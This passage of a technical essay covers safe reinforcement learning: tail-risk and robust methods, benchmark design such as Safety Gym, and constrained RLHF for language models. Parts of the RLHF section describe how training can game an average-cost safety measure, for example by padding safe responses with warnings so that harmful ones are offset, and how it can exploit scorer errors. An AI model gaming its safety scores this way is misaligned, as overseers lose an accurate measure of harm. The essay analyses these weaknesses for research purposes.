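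Rarer failures take even more episodes to detect. A failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 episodes. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure (in general, three divided by the probability). If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 episodes in total.

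Limiting the average cost doesn't avoid this problem, because rare failures make the average hard to estimate too. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure with a cost of 10,000, and otherwise has a cost of zero. The true mean is 10. About 90% of samples of 100 episodes will have a mean of zero, and the rest will have a mean of at least 100, so no sample of this size can give an estimate close to 10. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about 100,000 episodes.

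Average cost seems to take little data to estimate because benchmarks cap costs. An episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step has a total cost of at most 1,000, so a failure with probability 1 in 1,000 adds at most 1 to the mean. A tester who misses that failure makes only a small error compared with a budget of 25. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, a step can cost more than 1 because several violations can happen at once, but the cost is still capped. Real accidents often have no such cap, and estimating their average cost then requires knowing about the tail too.

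### How much data learning takes

Theorists measure the price of learning by sample complexity, the number of samples an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best one. Most results assume S states, A actions and a simulator that can produce a next state from any state and action on request. Ordinary reinforcement learning then needs about

S · A / ( (1 − γ)³ · ε² )

samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, as the comparisons below also do. They describe the hardest problems of each kind, and many real ones may be easier.

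Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, studied an agent that learns from its own episodes to maximise the CVaR of a whole episode. The agent's regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best CVaR during learning, grows at least in proportion to √(SAK/α) over K episodes. An agent with α = 0.1 therefore needs about ten times as many episodes as one that maximises the mean to reach the same average shortfall, and an agent with α = 0.01 needs about 100 times as many.

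For example, suppose one policy fails in 10% of episodes and another in 9%, with a cost of 1 for each failure and 0 otherwise. Their CVaRs at α = 0.1 are 1 and 0.9, so a CVaR gap of 0.1 comes from a gap of only 0.01 in failure rate. Detecting a gap ten times smaller would normally take 100 times as much data, but counts of rare events vary less, so the factor is roughly ten.

Wang, Kallus and Sun's algorithm achieves this rate if returns vary continuously. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) removes that condition for the leading term of the regret bound.

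The nested measure, which applies CVaR again at every step, needs much more data. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) derived upper and lower bounds for it in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bounds come to between 900 and 10,000 times the data needed for ordinary learning. Most of the gap between them depends on whether the data must grow as 1/α or 1/α². Mortensen and Talebi (2026) conclude that 1/α² is correct in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. This is hard to reconcile with the 1/α that is enough for a single decision, since an agent could apply the same kind of estimate at each step.

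Mortensen and Talebi also prove that no fixed number of samples is enough to learn the strict worst case. For example, an action that has turned out well in a million trials may be perfectly safe, or it may end in disaster one time in a billion. A million trials would almost certainly look the same in both cases, even though the worst outcomes are completely different.

The problem becomes learnable if every possible transition has probability at least p_min. Deng and colleagues show that the agent then needs about SA/p_min samples. With p_min = 0.001, the agent needs the tester's 3,000 trials for every action in every state, plus extra trials to avoid missing a transition in any of them. The formula doesn't depend on the accuracy ε because an agent that has seen every possible transition can compute the worst case exactly.

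### When robustness is nearly free

Robust learning can take less data than ordinary learning. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that samples from one simulator and has to find the policy with the best worst-case performance across all models within some distance of that simulator. The uncertainty sets are rectangular. The amount of data needed depends heavily on how the designer measures distance.

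Under total variation distance, up to a share σ of the transition probability can shift at each step. Learning a robust policy then never takes more data than ordinary learning, and with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, it takes about a twentieth as much. This is likely because, in the worst case, the agent has a 0.2 probability of moving to the worst state at every step, whatever it does. A good position then helps for only about five steps instead of 100, so there is much less of the future to estimate.

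Robust learning with the chi-squared divergence, which measures squared *relative* changes in probability, takes about 100 times as much data as ordinary learning at σ = 1 and γ = 0.99. The worst-case model can multiply small probabilities by large factors, so small errors in estimating them matter. It can raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1%, and one of 4 in 10,000 to about 2%. An agent that can't tell these two probabilities apart gets the worst case wrong by a factor of two. Under total variation with σ = 0.2, both would rise to about 20%.

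*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Learning with very small uncertainty sets needs no more data than ordinary learning. With γ = 0.99, this requires a divergence limit below 0.0001, which allows a probability of 10% to rise to only about 10.4%. For larger sets, the amount of data needed can depend on p_min, the probability of the rarest transition. Once the limit reaches log(1/p_min), the set allows any possible transition to become certain, and the agent is back to learning the strict worst case.

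These three sets of results assume a simulator that the agent can query anywhere. *ORVIT* (2025) covers agents that must learn from their own episodes. Its lower bound for Kullback–Leibler sets also grows as the rarest relevant transition becomes less likely. Its upper bound contains the factor exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode. For ten steps, this factor is about 10⁸⁷. The lower bound has no such factor, so most of it probably comes from the method of proof.

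Robustness requires little extra data for some sets of models, but a designer who chooses a set for that reason should still check that it covers the simulator's likely errors.

### Blindness to success

More data does not always help, because risk-averse training can get stuck. The standard way to improve CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) showed that an agent trained this way may never learn from its successes.

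The paper's main example is a maze with two routes to a target. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32 points, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short route crosses a zone where a guard stands in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The long route avoids the zone.

The agent loses an average of 6.4 points per trip to the guard, and the short route still has the higher mean return. But in the worst 5% of trips, the average loss to the guard is about 76 points. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 should therefore take the long route.

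The standard method ran 400 episodes per update and learned from the worst 20. At times, the agent took the long route in as many as half of its episodes, but none of these was among the worst 20, so the method discarded them. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst 20 episodes, and all 20 had a return of −32. The update depends on how far returns fall below the boundary of the tail, so the method learns nothing from an update in which all 20 returns are equal.

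Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. They prove that if the lowest-scoring quarter of episodes all have the same return, the probability that this method escapes within a million updates is below one in ten million. In the maze, as many as 90% of episodes had the same low return. Larger batches don't help, because they make it even less likely that a good episode ends up in the worst 5%. Starting from a policy trained to maximize average return doesn't help either, since that policy takes the short route.

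Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first narrows the tail gradually, so the agent starts by learning from all episodes and, over the first 80% of training, shifts to learning from only the worst 5%. On its own, this taught the agent the short route, because early training resembles maximising the mean. The second part is a sampler that learns which conditions lead to the worst returns and produces them more often, so the agent meets more guards and pays them more. CeSoR gives these episodes less weight to compensate. With the sampler alone, the agent overlooked the long route, but with both parts it learned to take that route.

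The sampler also reduces the amount of data needed. A method that uses only 5% of its episodes discards the other 95%, so sampling directly from the tail could in principle cut the data needed by a factor of 20. In practice the reduction is smaller, and it requires control over the training conditions. Such control is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible elsewhere, for example by collecting more driving data at dangerous times of day.

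Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR with α = 0.01 on a driving task, in which a car follows another that drives erratically and occasionally brakes hard. CeSoR cut the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than an agent that ignored risk.

Robust training seems to have a similar problem. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes unstable or overly cautious policies to keeping the degree of robustness fixed during training, and instead adjusts it as training proceeds.

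### Exploring with optimism

An agent can also miss a good policy because it explores too cautiously. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in WCSAC and introduces ORAC to correct it.

Like WCSAC, ORAC limits the CVaR of cost, but it explores as if reward were higher and cost lower than estimated, an approach OQ-SAC later borrowed. It adjusts each estimate more where the networks' predictions differ more. Because the cost estimate is still a CVaR, the agent stays cautious about random variation in cost while being optimistic about what it doesn't know. ORAC also lowers the weight on cost when the optimistic estimate is within the limit and raises it when the estimate is above the limit.

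McCarthy and colleagues added costs to the guarded maze, set a cost limit of 5, and trained each method ten times. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 20 when the guard is present and 2 otherwise. If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route costs 4.7 on average, which satisfies a limit on average cost, but the worst 5% of trips all cost 20.

| Method | Found the long route, guard in 15% of episodes | Found the long route, guard in 10% of episodes |
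|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian (average limit) | 0% | 0% |
| WCSAC (α = 0.05) | 60% | 30% |
| ORAC (α = 0.05) | 100% | 80% |

SAC-Lagrangian correctly took the short route every time, since its limit allows this. The WCSAC agents that failed took neither route. Exploration was still hard enough that McCarthy and colleagues added a small bonus in one corner of the maze to draw agents towards the long route.

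The advantage was smaller on the harder tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1, which used episodes of 400 steps, a cost limit of 10 and five million training steps. The next table gives return, then the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian (average limit) | 35.1 / 31.0 | 14.6 / 36.1 |
| WCSAC (α = 0.25) | 32.1 / 10.6 | 10.1 / 11.4 |
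| ORAC (α = 0.25) | 32.8 / 10.0 | 11.2 / 12.7 |

The differences between ORAC and WCSAC are well within the variation between runs. On PointGoal1, ORAC's tail limit cut the cost of the worst quarter by two thirds compared with SAC-Lagrangian, while reducing return by only 7%. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its own limit, with an average cost of 15.5, so some of that 7% loss comes from meeting any limit at all. On PointButton1, ORAC lost 23% of the return and still slightly exceeded the limit.

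Stronger protection reduced return much more in CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent manages a building's energy through occasional power cuts. The reward is negative and reflects the building's demand on the grid, while the cost reflects uncomfortable temperatures. With a limit of 720 on the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, ORAC's return was −1,299, compared with −606 for SAC-Lagrangian. The average cost of those worst episodes fell from 861 with SAC-Lagrangian to 703 with ORAC. But the average over all episodes fell almost as much, from 773 to 630, so most of the improvement was not specific to the worst episodes. SAC-Lagrangian had again exceeded its limit, and a lower limit on the average might have had much the same effect.

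ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during training. It explores optimistically, so it tries actions whose cost it may have underestimated, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a real machine.

### Lost reward and needless caution

Critics often say that tail and worst-case methods are too conservative. In *Safe RL*, for instance, Petrik (2023) calls the plain worst case "inflexible and overly conservative". Defenders can reply that the safety the designer asked for requires giving up reward.

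The reply is right when the limit itself rules out the more rewarding policies. In the coin-flip example, a limit of 25 on average cost allows a reward of 6, but the same limit on the worst tenth of episodes allows only 2.4. No algorithm can earn more under the second limit, so a designer who finds 2.4 too low should change the limit.

Giving up return is unnecessary for safety when another policy is at least as safe and earns more. Greenberg and colleagues trained agents to rent servers for a website with rare surges in traffic. The standard CVaR method kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR normally kept five, added more during surges, and did better both on average and in the worst episodes. The standard method kept the extra servers because training had failed, not because safety required them. Tetteh and Fleming found that return collapsed when they tightened constraints on navigation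 tasks. That was also a failure of training, since the tail cost stayed over the limit.

Some caution also comes from protecting against more than the user intended. With a rectangular uncertainty set, the drone gives up performance to guard against combinations of wind that can't occur. Nested risk measures avoid time inconsistency, but they can also add more caution than intended. Petrik shows results for five small problems from work on entropic value at risk, a tail measure stricter than CVaR. Policies that applied CVaR at every step scored worse than risk-neutral policies on all five. Policies that optimised entropic value at risk over the whole return scored better than risk-neutral policies on four.

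With neural networks, the highest reward that a limit allows is usually unknown, so low reward could be due to either the limit or the training. A designer can still try other algorithms, or a tighter limit on the average cost, and test every policy against the original limit. If one passes and earns more reward, the first policy was needlessly cautious. If none does, the limit may rule out higher reward, or all the methods tried may share a weakness that keeps them from finding a better policy.

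## Average-cost limits in the training of language models

Developers face the same choice of limits when they train language models, the programs behind chatbots. They want a model to be as helpful as possible without, for example, explaining how to build a weapon. The model is the policy, and an episode is one response to one prompt. The response receives a reward for being helpful and a cost for being harmful.

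The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

### Safe RLHF

A single preference score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore collected separate ratings. Crowdworkers labelled each response safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, and then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness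 and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, C(x, y), which should give harmful responses a positive score and safe ones a negative score.

Dai and colleagues begin with the goal they actually want, which is that every response to every prompt costs at most zero. They then relax it to an average, because the strict version is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning:

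maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ τ

The average covers all prompts and all responses. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the threshold τ, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

Dai and colleagues used Safe RLHF to train Alpaca-7B, a small model even in 2023, over three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still drew harmful responses and added them to the training set. The share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. The researchers also compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and the moderate ones improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

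Harm can evidently fall substantially under a limit on average cost, although the added prompts probably contributed to the fall.

It is not clear how much companies use such limits. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites published accounts of two other approaches. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers from 2022, one reward model covers both goals. In later papers, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI describe combining separate scores with hand-made rules. The latest of these accounts dates from 2024, so they do not establish how companies train their current models.

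### How safe responses offset harmful ones

Unlike the costs in earlier sections, costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so safe responses can cancel out harmful ones. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts. Ninety responses are very safe and have a cost of −5 each, and the other ten are seriously harmful and have a cost of 20 each. The average cost is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 20 = −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero.

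This model fails a threshold of −3, but it could meet the threshold without becoming any less harmful. For example, adding warnings to the 90 safe responses could lower their scores to −6 each, which would bring the average down to −3.4.

Markov's inequality no longer limits the tail either, because costs can now be negative.

The average also depends on which prompts the designer includes. If the ten dangerous prompts made up 25% of the total instead of 10%, the original model's average cost would be 1.25, which is over the limit. Adding harmless prompts to the training set lowers the average. This dependence on the choice of prompts is a serious weakness for a public chatbot, because people who want harmful answers choose their own prompts.

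### Penalising each harmful response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero and penalises what is left:

maximise E[ R(x, y) ] − λ · E[ max( C(x, y), 0 ) ]

In the example, the 90 safe responses now contribute nothing, so the average stays at 2 however safe they become. During training, RePO sorts each batch into safe and harmful responses. It optimizes the safe ones for helpfulness and balances helpfulness against cost for the harmful ones. The weight λ rises as long as any response is harmful, up to a fixed maximum.

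With that maximum, RePO in effect penalizes the average excess of cost over zero, whereas without it the method would correspond to requiring every response to be safe. RePO still uses an average, but one in which safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones.

Peng and colleagues first took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with an average limit did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They then compared the methods on two models:

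| Starting model | Safety training | Average cost | Safe, according to cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
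| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF's result on Llama is a clear case of offsetting. The average cost was almost 7 below zero, yet 23% of the responses were unsafe according to the cost model. But the comparison with RePO does not show that the average limit was the only problem, because RePO also had a lower average cost on both models. A lower threshold for Safe RLHF might have closed some of the gap, as it did for the robots on PointGoal1.

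### Training on the worst responses

Using CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of responses, also prevents safe responses from offsetting harmful ones. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) optimises CVaR instead of limiting it, and uses a single score instead of separate rewards and costs. Each update uses only the lowest-scoring responses in a batch. The fraction used shrinks gradually during training, as in CeSoR.

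One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and two were to continue other texts without toxic language. On the worst prompts, the risk-averse version of GPT-2 had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF. It was also less toxic on both of the other tasks. Stronger risk aversion made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The comparison doesn't show whether CVaR works better than a limit on average cost, because the RLHF baseline had no separate safety limit.

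In one published sample, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues that the acting "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment scorer gave this a good score, although it is an implausible continuation of such a negative review.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input, so that an operator can make it more or less cautious without retraining. For comparison, they also trained separate models at fixed values of α. In a test on harmful requests, where a higher score means less harm, a model trained on the worst 10% of responses scored 8.48 on the worst 20%, while a model trained on the worst 90%, which is close to the average, scored 5.57. The first model was also slightly better on the worst 80%, at 9.14 against 8.74. On film reviews, however, the more cautious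 model did worse than the near-average model on the worst 80%. The models were very small, with 70 million parameters.

Liu and colleagues object to averages because safe responses can offset harmful ones, but their own objective allows this between prompts because it calculates CVaR for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If the model in the 100-prompt example always gives the same response to the same prompt, the CVaR for each prompt is just its cost, and the average is −2.5 again. The method protects against an occasional bad response to a prompt that usually gets a good one, but it does not single out a prompt that always gets a bad one. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this by ranking responses to different prompts together.

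### Comparing whole distributions

RAD, a method from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, ranks the new model's responses by cost, does the same for the model before safety training, and compares the two lists rank by rank. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any rank, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. This is hard to enforce exactly, so RAD requires the improvements to add up to a set amount. The designer can give some ranks more weight, and putting all the weight on the worst responses gives a version based on CVaR.

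With equal weights, the requirement can be weaker than a limit on the average, because it counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose the original model's cost is always 0, and the new model's cost is −20 in 90% of responses and 100 in the rest. The improvements total 0.9 × 20 = 18, which meets a required improvement of 10. But the mean falls only to −8, so the new model would fail an average limit of −10. It would also fail the CVaR version of the requirement, because the worst tenth of its responses has not improved. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if no rank gets worse, and say that this condition is typically nearly met by the end of training.

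The RAD experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs per version. The cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for the version with equal weights. But the CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost.

That last result is better evidence against average-cost limits than RePO's. The model with the higher average cost gave fewer harmful responses, so a lower average cannot explain its advantage.

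### Newer methods that keep the average

Much of the work since 2025 keeps the limit on average cost and improves something else. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the Lagrangian method to multimodal models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates a response, without changing the model itself.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address the risk that a model meets the limit only by luck. They set some prompts aside and train on the others with a deliberately strict limit. They then use the unseen prompts to compute an upper bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns no model. The designer chooses the acceptable probability of approving a model whose true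 average cost exceeds the limit.

This protects against sampling error but not against offsetting. The model in the 100-prompt example has a mean cost of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. With 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the mean is about −2.1. The model would pass the test even though one response in ten is seriously harmful.

This method's cost model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. These comparisons can show that one response is more harmful than another, but adding 10 to the cost of both would not change the comparison, so the data do not establish zero as the boundary between safe and harmful.

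*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also requires safety during training. With high probability, every model its algorithm tries, including those used only for exploration, satisfies the safety constraints. The drawback is the amount of data needed. Halving the permitted error multiplies the theoretical bound on the number of human judgements by at least 128.

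### When the scorer is wrong

The best argument for average-cost limits here is that nobody can observe the true cost of a response. A robot simulator can record when the robot enters a hazard zone, but a cost model only estimates whether people would call a response harmful. A method that concentrates on the highest scores may therefore give extra weight to the cost model's mistakes.

These mistakes are common. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on data from all three rounds, it classified about 86% of responses correctly. Suppose 2% of a language model's responses are harmful, and the cost model misclassifies 14% of each kind. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags 17 of the 20 harmful ones and 137 of the 980 harmless ones. A method like RePO then penalises the flagged responses, nearly nine in ten of which are harmless. The true proportion may be lower, because the cost model is probably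 more reliable on extreme cases than on borderline ones.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., 2025) gives examples of such errors. Safe RLHF's cost model wrongly marked two responses as unsafe. One told a novelist's lock-picking character to call a locksmith. The other refused to help someone obtain government data, and was apparently marked unsafe because it contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". Pandit and colleagues partly blame ranking, which raises the cost of the less safe of two harmless responses. Five responses to a prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels.

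They keep the limit on the average, arguing that a limit on every response would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". This is a fair objection to a strict worst-case limit, where a single wrong score could decide the outcome. It applies less to RePO, which averages the excess cost over many responses. It is also hard to reconcile with their own statement that safety guarantees for individual responses are essential against people who try to trick the model.

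Averaging doesn't fix wrong scores either. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a scorer that reacts to keywords makes the same mistake every time. When very negative costs count in a model's favour, training can also exploit errors at the safe end of the scale.

If tail methods mainly exploited the scorer's errors, their advantage should shrink when a different judge rates the responses. The evidence is mixed. RePO's lead over Safe RLHF was larger when judged by GPT-4 than by the cost model, although the two judges rated mostly different prompts. RAD's lead nearly disappeared when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, its CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues warn that optimising a learned score can produce superficial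 improvements, and recommend human evaluation of the worst responses. A more direct test would be to train models under both kinds of limit with scorers of varying accuracy and have people judge the results.

A designer can keep the limit on average cost and still prevent most offsetting by using a cost that cannot be negative. Pandit and colleagues' cost model is a classifier trained on safety labels, with scores from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful. Even an exceptionally safe response cannot score below 0, so Markov's inequality applies again. If the average score is at most 0.05, at most 10% of responses can score 0.5 or more. Human evaluators preferred their language model's responses in about 60% of comparisons with earlier methods. Dai and colleagues found that using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost reduced harm much less than using their own cost model. But raw outputs can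 be negative, so that version still allowed offsetting.

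## Why safety research settled on averages, and what that shows

Heger warned in 1994 that relying on expected values could be dangerous, yet most of the robot and chatbot experiments described so far limit average cost. Safety researchers after 2017 neglected rare disasters somewhat, but did not ignore them entirely.

### How common average limits are

The most useful count comes from a table by Wachi and colleagues, which sorts 46 representative methods by the kind of limit they enforce. It also records which methods have a proof of safety during training and which are in a shared software library. The third column below leaves out methods that learn only from past data, because they take no risks during training.

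| What the method limits | Methods | Proof of safety during training | In a shared library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 22 | 1 of 17 | 13 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| Expected cost at each step | 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Total cost, with probability one | 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 |
| Cost at each step, with probability one | 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 |

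Just under half the methods limit expected total cost. Counting all three kinds of expectation gives 30 of 46, or about two thirds.

Of the eight methods published by 2018, CPO is the only one that limits expected total cost, while five limit the cost of every step with probability one. From 2019 to 2022, 20 of the 32 methods limit expected total cost. In 2023, only one of six does. Limiting expected total cost therefore seems to have become the default around 2019, two years after CPO.

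These figures don't measure the field's proportions, because Wachi and colleagues picked examples of seven formulations rather than trying to list every paper. None of the seven uses CVaR or an uncertainty set, so the table leaves out Chow and colleagues' methods, WCSAC and all the robust methods. A full count would add many papers on both sides.

Other papers also describe limits on average cost as the norm. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that most methods for constrained Markov decision processes limit cumulative cost, and only a few limit the cost of each step. When Yang and colleagues introduced WCSAC in 2021, they already called the limit on expected cost the "traditional" constraint.

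Some research communities never adopted constraints on average cost. Control engineers usually want a constraint to hold at every moment. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of simulated control tasks whose constraints take the form c(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step, where x is the state of the system and u the control input. Users can add sensor noise, wind or a wrong estimate of the robot's mass to see whether the constraint still holds. Shielding methods state safety rules in a formal language and block actions that would break them. Robust methods guard against the worst model in a set, though often by limiting the average cost under that model.

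The claim that safety research settled on averages is therefore most accurate for work that trains neural networks by trial and error, usually on simulated robots, which is a large part of the field.

### What Safety Gym proposed

The paper that introduced Safety Gym in November 2019 is probably the most influential in that part of the field. Ray and colleagues wrote it because papers on safe exploration used different tasks and tests, so nobody could tell which methods worked best. Some authors compared graphs of average cost by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted how often the agent entered an undesirable state during training. OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that researchers had not yet agreed on how to formalise the problem.

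Ray and colleagues proposed to "standardize constrained RL as the main formalism for safe exploration". They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task and that constraints are a natural way to do so, but they did not endorse any particular algorithm. In support, they noted that in engineering, making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, citing NASA's safety requirements among other sources. They also noted that constrained methods work with large neural networks.

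These arguments for constraints apply just as well to a limit on CVaR or on the probability of failure. Some even suggest a constraint stricter than one on an average. The abstract says that robots working with people should *never* injure them while exploring, which sounds like an almost-sure constraint. NASA set its threshold for the Mars rovers on the probability of a safe landing.

Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints, limits on CVaR and separate limits for each state as possible extensions of the framework. Safety Gym reports only the cost of each step, so the algorithm determines the form of the constraint and the designer sets the budget. The paper's objection to risk measures on *return*, that they mix safety with task performance, doesn't apply to CVaR calculated on a separate cost.

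Yet in their own experiments they required average episode cost to be at most 25. They call the constrained Markov decision process, which usually constrains expected cost, the "de-facto standard", but they give no argument for preferring an expectation to the alternatives they list.

### How the benchmark scored safety

Safety Gym's protocol measures three averages: return per episode, cost per episode, and cost rate over all of training. Ray and colleagues expected the cost rate to be controversial and defended it. It allows a fairer comparison than total cost between training runs of different lengths, although harm done early in a very long run can end up having little effect on the rate. It is also easy to relate to the budget, since a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

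They also suggested ranking every agent that misses the constraint strictly below every agent that meets it, so that no amount of reward can make up for missing it. But because the constraint is on average cost, this rule can produce odd rankings. Suppose agent X has a cost of 26 in every episode, while agent Y has a cost of 0 in 39 episodes out of 40 and 960 in the other. Y's average is 24, so it ranks above X, even if X earns far more reward.

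To compare algorithms across several tasks, Ray and colleagues first calculate by how much each trained agent's average cost exceeds the budget:

max( 0, average episode cost − 25 )

They then divide by the corresponding figure for plain PPO and average the results over tasks and training runs. Taking the maximum with zero is sensible because it prevents results well under budget on one task from offsetting results over budget on another. The protocol doesn't do the same for episodes, so a safe episode can still offset a dangerous one.

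Applying the same formula to each episode before averaging would close that gap. X would then score 1 and Y about 23.4, which reverses their order. The calculation uses the same test episodes and is barely more complicated. The result is also the average excess in the CVaR formula, with the threshold set at the budget.

### The first results

Safety Gym has 18 tasks with safety costs, which combine three robots (a simple "point", a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) with three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two obstacle densities. Another nine tasks have no obstacles, to test whether an algorithm can do the job at all. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each of the 18 tasks, for 10 million steps with the simpler robots and 100 million with Doggo. In the next table, plain PPO scores 1 on every measure.

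| Algorithm | Return | Cost above budget | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but it exceeded the budget on nearly every task, while the Lagrangian methods roughly met it. This contradicted the comparison in the original CPO paper, and Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder than the old ones. Because they had tuned all the algorithms by hand, they cautioned that the scores might not be the best each could achieve.

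The Lagrangian methods were safe partly because they did so little. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0% of PPO's and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 5%, although the unconstrained algorithms had learned to run. On the Doggo tasks, which make up a third of the benchmark, no algorithm could meet even a limit on average cost and still perform the task.

The results also changed what researchers worked on. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) writes that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and led to his work with Stooke on steadier Lagrangian methods. Those methods kept an agent's average cost, which the benchmark measured, closer to its limit.

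### From Safety Gym to CRAX

Safety Gym depended on software that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark on newer software. It kept the three robots and three jobs, and added more robots, camera images and tasks with several agents. It defines the problem as maximising expected reward within a limit on expected discounted cost. The release included SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms.

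Many of the same researchers at Peking University also produced OmniSafe, a larger library. Of the 46 methods in Wachi and colleagues' table, 12 are available in OmniSafe. Ten of these limit expected total cost, and two require the total to stay within budget with probability one. Wachi and colleagues say the easiest way to train a safe agent is to use an algorithm from one of the popular libraries. Anyone who follows this good practical advice will probably be limiting average cost.

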